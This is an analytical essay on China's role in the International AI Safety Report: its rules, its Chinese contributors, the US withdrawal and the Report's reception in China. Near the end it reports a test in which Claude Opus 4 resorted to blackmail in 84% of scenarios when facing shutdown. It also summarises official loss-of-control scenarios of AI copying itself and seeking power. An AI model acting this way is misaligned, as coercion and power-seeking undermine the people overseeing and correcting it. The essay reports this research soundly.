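# Chinese scientists in the International AI Safety Report

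## How the report came about and how it is made

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI, which is AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. A writing group drafts the text with guidance from senior advisers, and about 30 governments each nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel (the Panel), which comments on the drafts. China has had a nominee on the Panel since the beginning. Both China and the United States backed the project at its start, so the Report is also a test of whether states that compete over AI can use shared science to agree on its dangers.

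### The summit at Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. On the first day he said Beijing was ready to collaborate more on an international governance framework, according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). The same day 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union agreed a joint declaration (BusinessLIVE, *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley Declaration*, 2023).

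In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning in the most capable models. They pointed to deliberate misuse and to problems of keeping AI under control, were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be catastrophic. Their agenda was to identify risks of shared concern and build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them, while each country developed its own policies, which could differ according to national circumstances and law. China therefore agreed to work towards a common view of the risks, but not to common rules.

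The Report serves the first part of that agenda. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed it a week before the summit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, as his inspiration and said every country had committed to nominate experts. The mandate is a short statement by the British chair of the summit, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). It records that the countries represented, including China, agreed to support an independent international report under Bengio. He and his writers were to summarise the best existing research without producing new material, and to make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

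This makes the Report a scientific assessment, which is an expert review of what existing research shows, written for decision-makers and usually without policy recommendations. People often mention such assessments alongside consensus statements and joint testing. A consensus statement is a short text of shared views or demands that individual scientists sign. Its signatories need not review any evidence or be asked by a government, and they are free to call for a treaty or a ban, which the Report's writers are not. In joint testing, government bodies from several countries examine AI models together or by agreed methods.

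Joint testing also began at Bletchley, on the day the Report was mandated, but without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists as participants ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US), the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They planned to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society, to work towards shared methods, and to collaborate with governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), "all countries in attendance" welcomed the Report, but only "a number of countries" agreed to testing.

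Reviewing published papers exposes no secrets, whereas testing unreleased models for uses such as cyberattacks requires access to commercial systems and produces results that governments may want to keep from a rival. China has therefore been included in the assessment but not in the testing since the first week.

### Editions and updates

The project began as the "State of the Science" report. In February 2024, in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, British ministers presented a Panel of 32 members, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The project took its present title with the January 2025 edition.

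| Date | Publication | People |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report, ahead of the Seoul summit | 75 experts |
| January 2025 | First full edition, ahead of the Paris summit | 96 experts |
| October 2025 | First Key Update: capabilities and what they imply for risks | 18 writers |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update: technical safeguards and risk management | 13 writers |
| February 2026 | Second full edition, ahead of the summit in India | Over 100 experts |

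When the January 2025 edition came out, the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* referred to 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries". The number is rounded up from 96 and, more importantly, countries did not put forward all of these experts. Governments and international organisations nominate only the members of the Panel. The chair picks the writers and senior advisers himself, so a researcher from a Chinese university who appears in the list of contributors may have no link to the Chinese government's nomination.

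The Key Updates were introduced because the field changes quickly. In the foreword to the first (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*), Bengio wrote that significant changes can occur within months and sometimes weeks, too fast for a yearly publication. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*) followed about six weeks later.

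The February 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers fewer topics than the 2025 edition. It deals with "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio's reasons were that frontier risks are highly uncertain, so careful analysis is most valuable there, and that a narrow Report would complement broader efforts such as the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Report still covers malicious use (including cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (including loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control) and a few systemic risks such as effects on jobs.

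That edition appears to be the latest as of early October 2026, and no third Key Update seems to have come out. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page that officials revised on 1 June 2026, still reported two Key Updates since January 2025.

### How an edition takes shape

The rules date from February 2024. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists them in a few pages, as 33 numbered principles and procedures. Together with Bengio and colleagues' account of the review process in the 2026 edition, they give a fairly complete picture of how the report is made.

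1. The chair appoints the writers and the senior advisers. The secretariat, the administrative staff, handles recruitment and may advise him, but the choice is his. In 2026 he had 33 writers, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers, and 24 senior advisers.
2. The writers draft. They may cite work that has not gone through peer review, since the field moves fast, but only sources of high quality. They have to make clear where experts agree, and where and why they do not.
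3. Outside specialists read the early drafts of the parts they know about.
4. The team puts together a consolidated draft and sends it to the Panel, to the senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The companies in 2026 numbered 18, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no Chinese developer.
5. The Panel discusses drafts with the chair, who presides over its meetings. The 2024 rules require at least two such meetings for each report. The secretariat collects the members' comments and coordinates the edits that follow.
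6. The chair settles the text.

Paragraph 17 gives the chair "final decision-making authority" over the scope, the composition of the writing group and the content, including the final wording. Paragraphs 22 to 24 limit the Panel to an advisory role.

Under paragraphs 31 to 33, when members of the Panel disagree, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If the meetings don't produce one, the chair decides. The secretariat then shares a near-final version with the Panel, and members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

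Under these rules, a nominee from Beijing, like any other nominee, has a right to a hearing and to recorded dissent, but no veto. A government that dislikes a sentence about loss of control cannot strike it out, as it could try to do in the IPCC, where governments approve the summaries line by line. Since no government approves the text, none has committed itself to any sentence in it, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the Report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. The rules make the Report independent of governments but leave it without their endorsement. That is probably a good trade-off for getting the science right, but it makes the Report weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes.

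### Whether the rules changed for 2026

Paragraph 15 of the 2024 rules limits their provisions on organisation and disputes to the first report, which comprises the interim version and the January 2025 edition. Paragraph 14 calls for a review before any further report, but it is unclear whether that review took place. The UK government's web page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists only one change between first publication and July 2025, an updated list of Panel members. No revised procedures have come to light since.

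The description of the roles changed. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the Panel "provided technical feedback only", a phrase already used in both Key Updates of late 2025. They also write that the writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, whereas the 2024 rules give the final decision to the chair alone. Reviewers' comments go in "where appropriate". The 2026 account of the process does not mention the search for consensus in the Panel or the right to a dissenting footnote, but it is brief, so the omission does not prove that either was dropped.

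This wording probably protects the Panel's nominees, though it could be read as a demotion of the Panel. Many nominees are serving officials, who might otherwise be accused of committing their governments to something by commenting on a chapter. The sentence directly after the phrase about technical feedback says that neither the Report nor its Panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. On either reading, the nominees comment as technical reviewers, and the Panel is not a place where governments negotiate.

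Its membership has also changed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has joined the EU and the UN as a nominating organisation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists members nominated by 29 countries and these three organisations, one each. The countries include China but not the United States.

### Money, copyright and a permanent home

Britain commissioned the Report and has administered it ever since. In 2026 the secretariat had nine people at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and five at Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal where Bengio is scientific adviser. The Crown has owned the copyright from the start and publishes the text under an open licence that lets anyone reuse it. The full cost is hard to establish because the 2024 rules contain no budget, and the contributor pages of the 2026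 edition list the writers' employers but not who, if anyone, paid them for this work.

In the January 2025 press release for the first full edition, the UK government promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". It said the question might come up in the talks around the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, or in the international network of government AI safety institutes. The choice matters a good deal for China, which would have a say in the host body if the secretariat moved to the UN, where it is a permanent member of the Security Council, but does not belong to the institute network. Thirteen months later, the UK still provided the secretariat and had announced no successor.

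For now, the staff who collate the Chinese nominee's comments work partly in an institute that belongs to that network. The rules do not put the nominee at a disadvantage because of this, but a Chinese official who wanted to dismiss the Report as a British product could point to its copyright page.

### What would count as a joint understanding

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared understanding of risk but did not define it. A workable definition is that different countries have compatible views about which risks exist, how serious they are and what evidence supports those judgments. Views can be compatible at three levels, and evidence of compatibility at one level is easy to mistake for evidence of it at another.

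A **shared text** is one whose wording is endorsed by several governments or by people they have sent. The Bletchley Declaration is an example. The Report is only partly a shared text, because the governments that nominate Panel members do not approve its contents.

**Shared beliefs among experts** exist when researchers in different countries, looking at the same evidence, judge the risks in roughly the same way. Joint work on the Report is a weak sign of this, because the chair chooses the writers and advisers and may well choose people who already take the subject seriously. Surveys of researchers, or papers they write for readers at home, would be better evidence.

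**Shared beliefs among officials** are compatible views held by the people who draft regulations, spend public money and negotiate abroad. The Report has one formal channel to these officials. Under the terms published with the Panel's July 2025 membership list (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*), members "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries. The terms give each nominee this task but don't show whether anyone in a ministry reads the findings.

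Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at another. Diplomats can sign a sentence that each side reads differently, and the Bletchley Declaration makes this easier by allowing countries to classify risks according to national circumstances. Chinese and American scientists can agree about a danger while their governments focus on other things. Officials on both sides may also privately share a worry but refuse to put it in writing, because the admission would look like weakness or invite demands for inspection.

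## Who takes part from China and whom they speak for

Four people from organisations in mainland China have worked on the Report, and the same four appear in all three editions. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is China's nominee on the Panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, are senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, is in the writing group. One Chinese company, the model developer Zhipu.ai, also reviewed the 2025 edition before publication.

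The table combines the contributor lists from the interim edition (Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, 2024), the full edition that the UK government published in January 2025, and the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues.

| Mainland China | Organisation | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nominee | Nominee | Nominee |
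| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Concordia AI | Writer | Writer | Writer |
| Zhipu.ai | (company) | – | Industry reviewer | – |

Hong Kong is part of China but has its own legal system, and its two contributors were brought in by the chair rather than nominated by Beijing, so they are listed in a separate table.

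| Hong Kong | Organisation | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila Khalatbari | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Writer | Writer | – |
| Pascale Fung | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, later Meta | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | – |

Both lists with Fung's name carry a note that she gave her advice before she joined Meta.

Zeng still appears to be China's nominee. The UK government's membership list of 4 July 2025 shows him in that role. The 2026 edition lists only the countries and organisations that nominated someone, but the paper version by Bengio and colleagues, dated 24 February 2026, has an author list of 92 names, including Zeng and all 32 nominees. No change of nominee is known since then.

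### What the four do elsewhere

Zeng has the closest ties to government. According to his Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) biography, *Yi Zeng* (2025), he is a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He also directs a Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment". Superalignment is research on keeping AI systems that surpass humans in line with human intentions. His research is on brain-inspired AI, ethics and philosophy.

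Zeng also advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. He has been a member of its National Governance Committee of Next Generation Artificial Intelligence since 2019, according to *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page on the website of BrainCog, his brain-inspired AI project. Wu Zhaohui, who led for China at Bletchley, was a vice-minister at the same ministry. The ministry could plausibly have proposed Zeng for the Panel, but no public document seems to show which office picked him. He has also advised the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization on AI, and he co-chairs an AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body.

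Yao is a computer scientist and, like Bengio, a Turing Award winner. He is dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Zhang is a chair professor at Tsinghua and the founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research.

Bengio knew Yao and Zhang before he appointed them. According to a Chinese-language news item from Tsinghua University, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the three of them started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023, a month before Bletchley, with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who is also a senior adviser. Bengio therefore chose people who already took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. That is a sensible way to find advisers, but Yao's and Zhang's presence is weak evidence of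 what Chinese AI researchers in general think.

Ng is the only one of the four who drafts text, and the only one whose employer is neither a university nor a state academy. Her employer, Concordia AI, works on AI safety and governance. In the 2025 edition, the secretariat thanked the organisation separately for its support and comments.

### How large the Chinese share is

Four of the 96 experts who contributed to the 2025 report (4.2%) were from mainland China. One was among the 33 nominees, two were among the 32 senior advisers, and one was among the 28 members of the writing group. Including the two contributors from Hong Kong raises the share to 6.3%.

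The mainland share fell slightly, from four of 75 experts (5.3%) in the interim edition to four of 92 named authors (4.3%) in 2026. The interim edition also had two experts from Hong Kong, which brought the share to 8%, but the 2026 edition had none. The number of writers rose from 16 to 33 between the two editions, and Ng is still the only one at a mainland organisation.

In 2025 China had more experts than other large Asian countries. Institutions in Japan and India supplied one each, and institutions in South Korea supplied two. But at least 25 of the 96 experts worked at American institutions, about six for every one from mainland China. That is a wide gap for a project that both governments supported at the outset and that covers a technology in which these two countries lead.

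These counts go by employer because the lists don't give nationalities. They would leave out a Chinese citizen at a European university, but they include Zhang because he works in Beijing. Tsinghua describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a category for people without Chinese citizenship. Employer is probably the better criterion here, since the question is whose institutions and debates are in contact with the Report.

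### Zhipu's review and the American Entity List

The interim edition had no industry reviewers. For the 2025 edition the secretariat brought in 14 companies, and Zhipu.ai was the only one from mainland China. OpenAI did not join until 2026. No public record shows what Zhipu commented on or whether the writers changed anything in response.

In January 2025, the month this edition came out, the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may not receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. The Department of Commerce announced the decision on 15 January in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and the rule took effect the next day. It covers Zhipu and nine related companies and requires a licence for every item under American export controls, with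 a presumption of refusal (Federal Register, 2025). The stated reason was that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis and would not substantially harm its business, according to Zhang Yushuo (2025) in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Staff at the regulatory news service MLex wrote in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) that the listing would probably affect business confidence and international cooperation.

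A year later, none of the Report's 18 industry reviewers was a mainland Chinese company. There is no evidence that this resulted from Zhipu's listing. The American rule restricts exports to Zhipu. It does not mention the Report and is not aimed at comments that Zhipu sends to London. The dates don't suggest a hasty expulsion. The writing period for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, so Zhipu had presumably sent its comments before the listing, and the edition still named the company when it came out about two weeks after the listing.

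There are ordinary explanations too. Zhipu may have declined a second round, or the secretariat may not have asked. Two other 2025 reviewers, Shutterstock and Lelapa AI, also dropped out, and neither was on the Entity List. The listing may still have made someone in the secretariat or at Zhipu more cautious. A letter or an interview could settle the matter, but none has surfaced.

American, Korean and Emirati companies could correct mistakes about their systems in the 2026 draft as industry reviewers, but no mainland Chinese company had that opportunity. This matters for the Report's content because Chinese developers build some of the models it has to cover. Bengio's note at the front of the 2025 edition, for example, discusses R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that month.

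### What the Chinese contributors have said about their work

Two of the four commented publicly when the interim edition appeared in May 2024. Both statements are in the UK government's press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. Yao's was one line: "A timely and authoritative account on the vital issue of AI safety."

Zeng also wrote that he was glad his "major suggestions" as a member of the Panel had gone into the report at different levels, from the beginning to the final version. He did not think people would be able to prevent all the risks in the report and beyond it. He thought the report was a good starting point, and that contributors from many countries had worked on it together "for the world".

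Zeng's statement is the best evidence that a Chinese nominee has influenced the Report, but it is fairly weak. He did not identify his suggestions, so outsiders cannot trace them to a passage. The British government had commissioned the text and chose the quotations, and contributors to a launch announcement rarely complain. Still, Zeng could have praised the text without mentioning his part in it, as Yao did. It seems likely that Zeng made substantial comments and that the writers accepted a good number of them, at least in the first round.

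Zeng has the right to have a dissent noted in the text, but there is little evidence of its use. The interim edition has a short "Differing views" section at the end. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such section, although a dissent could still be in a footnote. There is no known public statement by Zeng distancing himself from any of the three editions.

### Chosen by a state, working for a state, speaking for a state

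The terms used for Panel members leave open whether Zeng's agreement counts as China's. In the 2024 rules, the UK government called the members "nominated representatives". On the chair's website, Bengio and colleagues wrote that every participating nation and organisation "nominated a representative". A representative can be a delegate who carries instructions, or just someone who comes from a place and was put forward by it.

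A government's choice of nominee shows that it finds the person acceptable and perhaps useful. What else the choice shows depends largely on who the person is. The British list of July 2025 named 28 national nominees, with two seats vacant. About half of the nominees worked in ministries or government agencies. Switzerland sent a deputy head of innovation from its economics department, and Türkiye sent a director general from its industry ministry. Japan sent a Sony executive. China sent a professor, as did Brazil, Chile and India.

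Beijing may have made that choice because it wanted a competent scientist in a scientific job. It may also have preferred someone whose comments would not bind anybody, so that it could learn what was going into the text without taking responsibility for it. Everything on record is compatible with either motive, or with both.

Working for a state institution ties a scientist to the government less closely than it may sound. Three of the four contributors are on a public payroll, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences belongs to the state and Tsinghua is a public university. Stuart Russell is also on a public payroll, at the University of California, and no one takes his advice as the state of California's position. The comparison has limits, because Chinese universities have Communist Party committees and a professor in Beijing probably has less freedom to contradict his government in public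 than one in Berkeley. This could keep a Chinese contributor from saying certain things, but it does not make what he does say an official statement.

To speak for a state, a person needs its authority to commit it to something. Wu Zhaohui had that authority at Bletchley, where he told the other delegations what the Chinese government was ready to do. The Report's rules give nominees no such authority, and Bengio and colleagues describe the Panel's contribution to the 2026 edition as technical feedback only. But the rules don't forbid nominees from consulting their ministries before they comment, and an official from a commerce or industry department is unlikely to comment without considering his employer's interests. It is not known whether Zeng clears his comments with anyone in Beijing.

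At a seminar in Beijing on 3 September 2024, he said that AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing for international influence, but are needed because each country faces risks it cannot fully anticipate, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024). The newspaper introduced him as a member of the UN's advisory body on AI and the director of a research centre, but did not mention his seat on the Panel. He holds so many posts that it is often unclear in which capacity he is speaking, so his remarks should not be taken as Chinese policy without other evidence.

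### What "backing" means

Press reports have credited China with a larger role than the Report itself does. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication for insurers, carried a news report that the first full edition was "backed by 30 countries including the U.S. and China", which it called rare cooperation between the two countries. A TIME newsletter went further, stating that 30 governments and international organisations, including China, had "cosigned" the 2026 edition.

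The 2024 and 2025 editions carry a disclaimer that the report "does not represent the views" of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported its development. The 2026 edition changed this to "does not necessarily represent". The new wording allows for a government to agree with the text, as some surely do, but it does not make any of them a signatory.

The stronger claim, that the countries themselves back the Report, may have come from shortening a sentence. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for the 2026 edition, attributes the backing to the Panel, whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. If the Panel is left out, the countries become the backers. The Australian government's web page about the edition by Bengio and colleagues is more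 careful. It calls Liming Zhu "Australia's representative" on the Panel and, in the same introduction, attributes the Report to independent experts.

China backs the project in the sense that it agreed at Bletchley to support the making of such a report and has kept a nominee on the Panel through three editions. That support does not amount to accepting the findings of any chapter, so a claim such as "China agrees that loss of control is a serious risk" needs a Chinese source.

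### The American withdrawal

The behaviour of the United States suggests that a government's place on the list means something, despite the disclaimers.

Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was the American nominee for the May 2024 and January 2025 editions. His department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, the same month that he and Zhipu were both named in the report. On the British list of July 2025, half a year into Donald Trump's second term, the nominee was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, so the new administration seems to have filled the seat before giving it up. By February 2026 the United States had left, the only one of the 30 countries in the January 2025 edition to do so.

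Bengio confirmed the withdrawal when the 2026 edition came out, saying the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not answer questions about it. Nobody outside the administration seems to know whether officials disliked the content or wanted less to do with international bodies. The second explanation is plausible because the country had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

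The published procedures contain no step at which a government signs, so Bengio's remark about signing most likely means that each government could say whether it wanted its nominee and its name in the final version. If so, China made a small political choice by staying on the list, and in 2026 it did so although the United States was not listed. This shows that Beijing is willing to be seen taking part, but it is far from showing that Beijing agrees with the text.

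American researchers stayed involved when their government left. The table compares China and the United States in the 2026 edition. The American figures are minimums, because some organisations work in more than one country.

| 2026 edition | China (mainland) | United States |
|---|---|---|
| National nominee on the Panel | Yes | No |
| Writers (of 33) | 1 | At least 10 |
| Senior advisers (of 24) | 2 | At least 9 |
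| Industry reviewers (of 18) | 0 | At least 5 |

The United States does the largest share of the work on the Report, but its government did not consent to appear in the 2026 edition, while China's did. News stories that use "backing" to mean both doing the work and consenting to appear will mislead readers about both countries.

### A seat or writers

If a country could have either a nominee on the Panel or a good number of people in the writing group, but not both, which would do more to help rival states understand the risks in the same way?

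The first argument for the seat is that it can bring the findings to policymakers, since only a nominee has the task of promoting them at home. Zeng sits on a ministry's committee and heads an institute that bears Beijing's name, so he could take a finding to people who write rules. A researcher at Princeton who drafts a section has no such task, and the American administration has just declined to be associated with his work. The seat also lets a government's nominee see the draft early and object while the text can still change. Finally, it makes the Report harder to dismiss, because an official in Beijing who called it a Western product would have to explain why China's own nominee had commented on three editions.

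All of this depends on whether Zeng, the nominee, uses his position. A seat can be a courtesy, and the list would include a Chinese name even if he never briefed ministers. Because he is a professor and not a serving official, it is easier to imagine that he never does.

The argument for giving more weight to the writers is that they decide which studies to cite, how confident a sentence should sound and what counts as a disagreement among experts, while a nominee can only comment on the result. Views formed by drafting together are also likely to last longer, since each writer has had to defend a sentence against someone who knew the literature. On this argument, one writer at a Beijing organisation, out of 33 in total, is too few for a text meant to be internationally shared. Most of the literature the group can check at first hand will be in English, and no rule ensures that research in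 Chinese is read as closely.

The group also gets some knowledge of China through Scott Singer, a writer of the 2026 edition who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He co-wrote *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study of CnAISDA, the association of Chinese institutions that acts abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Such work can keep the Report from making mistakes about China, but it is an outsider's account, and a sceptical reader in Beijing has less reason to recognise his own view of the risks in it than in a text that Chinese researchers had helped to write.

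Writers also have the advantage of staying when governments leave, as the past year has shown. The American seat disappeared within seven months of the list that included Warren, while at least ten writers at American institutions carried on. If a future Chinese government lost interest, Ng and the two senior advisers could in principle continue too, although this would probably be harder for them than for their American colleagues.

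The objection to this case is that people who agree to write for the Report are likely to think its subject is important. Chinese and American writers who share that view might agree with each other but be unable to persuade anyone in their own governments.

Which consideration matters more depends on the country. American companies and universities produce much of the research in the Report, so officials in Washington have many other ways to learn what is in it and lose relatively little knowledge when the American seat is empty. They do lose the signal to others that the United States takes part. China is outside the joint testing that began at Bletchley, so the Panel gives Beijing a rarer kind of access. The Chinese seat therefore probably contributes more to a joint understanding than the American one did, provided that Zeng passes on what he learns. For the same reason, the shortage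 of Chinese writers is the more serious gap in the text itself, because few other contributors can supply what they know.

The shortage of writers from Chinese institutions is also easier to fix than the vacant American seat, which only the American government can fill. The chair can appoint more of these writers under his existing powers, without a nomination from Beijing, if he can find people who are willing and whose employers let them accept.

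## How the report has been received in China

As China's nominee, Yi Zeng is tasked with promoting the Report's findings at home, but there is little public evidence of how he has done this. Chinese readers can find the Report mainly through a summary that the British government published and the work of a few university researchers. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators have written the danger of losing control of AI into official documents, sometimes in terms close to the Report's. They may not have got the idea from the Report, because Chinese scientists and diplomats were discussing the danger before the Report existed.

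### The Chinese summary

The January 2025 edition has a partial Chinese version, provided by the British government. *国际人工智能安全报告* (the Report's title in Chinese; Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) contains the chair's note, the key findings and the executive summary in about 15 pages, so Chinese officials can read the main findings without knowing English. Questions about the text go to addresses in London and Montréal. It is unclear whether Zeng or anyone else in China helped to circulate it.

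The translation could lead newcomers to confuse general-purpose AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. Its term for general-purpose AI, 通用型人工智能, differs by one character from 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The translators left that character out in at least two places, a chart caption and a sentence about benefits, so both read as if they were about AGI. They also repeated a statement about new research on bias and loss of control immediately after making it. The Chinese contributors would probably have caught these errors in a careful reading, so perhaps none of them checked the final version.

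### Press, universities and conferences

The clearest example of state media coverage of the 2026 edition is an English-language China Daily article, *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), about a seminar at a Washington think tank. It quotes Bengio and two of the Report's writers and mentions China among the countries behind the experts, but names none of the Chinese contributors.

Xu gave a good deal of space to Chinese achievements, including a 24.2% share of the world's notable models in 2024, voluntary safety commitments by 17 companies, and the government's AI Safety Governance Framework. The article credits the Framework with structured guidance on risks, but does not make clear whether this praise came from the Report or from the seminar. It also reprints a less flattering passage, in which the Report warns that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.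 Chinese developers publish many of these models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The article does not mention loss of control. An English article from Washington is poor evidence that state media have told people in China about the findings, though there may well be Chinese-language coverage too.

Commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai is better evidence of interest within China. In February 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) announced an article about the new edition on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing platform. Liu and Yuan, both research assistants at Fudan's centre for global AI governance, asked whether the world had become safer since the first edition or faced a more complex situation.

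Yuan also worked on *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in Global AI Governance"), a longer study that the centre prepared for the July 2026 World AI Conference, China's main AI event. In it, Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that governments have given safety a lower priority but that scientists still cooperate on it, and they call the Report's January 2025 edition the landmark of that cooperation. (The lead author is Yao Xu, not the Report's adviser Andrew Yao.) They also argue that technical work on model evaluation, risk frameworks and incident reporting could narrow the differences in how countries perceive risk, and that it is less politically sensitive than other ways to start cooperating. This view is close to the idea behind the Report.

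In a chapter on loss of control, the Fudan researchers also used a finding from the 2026 edition about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a programmer about 30 minutes, and the length of tasks they could complete at that rate was doubling every seven months. The researchers added that autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. Yao and colleagues took most of their other evidence on loss of control from other sources, citing Stanford's AI Index, an article in *Science*, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of scenarios when it faced being shut down. The Report is one of many references in their study, and two publications from one centre are weak evidence of how Chinese academia as a whole has received it.

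Bengio has also spoken to Chinese audiences in person. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* newsletter on the July 2025 World AI Conference records that he gave a keynote speech and took part in a safety session organised by CnAISDA, but its account of these sessions does not mention the Report. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the January 2025 edition, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body. Hinton also met a vice-minister at the Ministry of Science and Technology, which Zeng advises. The official accounts of the meetings don't reveal which risks they discussed. Some people who work on the Report evidently have access to senior Chinese officials, but they have it because they are famous scientists, and they may never have brought up the Report.

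A citation in a Chinese regulation or technical standard would be much stronger evidence that the findings had reached the people who write the rules. Press accounts of the main official texts do not mention such a citation, but journalists seldom report on references.

### What Chinese official texts say about the risks

The main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which appeared in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It was the first such document to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The framework states that nobody can rule out future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, developing self-awareness and seeking power, and so competing with humans for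 control.

The regulator released an expanded version in September 2025. It includes a new scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. It also adds a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reported that a later expert commentary on the regulator's website described the purpose as guarding against risks to human survival.

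These were general principles. In May 2026 the regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines for AI agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the Reuters report.

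Official statements on misuse are more scattered. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and keep AI under human control. MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, quotes the speech in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A year earlier, Concordia AI reported, Yu Xiaohui had warned more specifically that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that helps to set standards.

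The table places these claims beside findings from the Chinese summary of the January 2025 edition.

| Subject | Chinese position | The Report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might compete with humans for control (Framework, 2024) | Existing systems lack the ability, and experts disagree widely about the next several years |
| AI agents | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users keep the final decision (guidelines, 2026) | Users may not know what their agents are doing, attackers may hijack them, and methods for managing the risks are only beginning to form |
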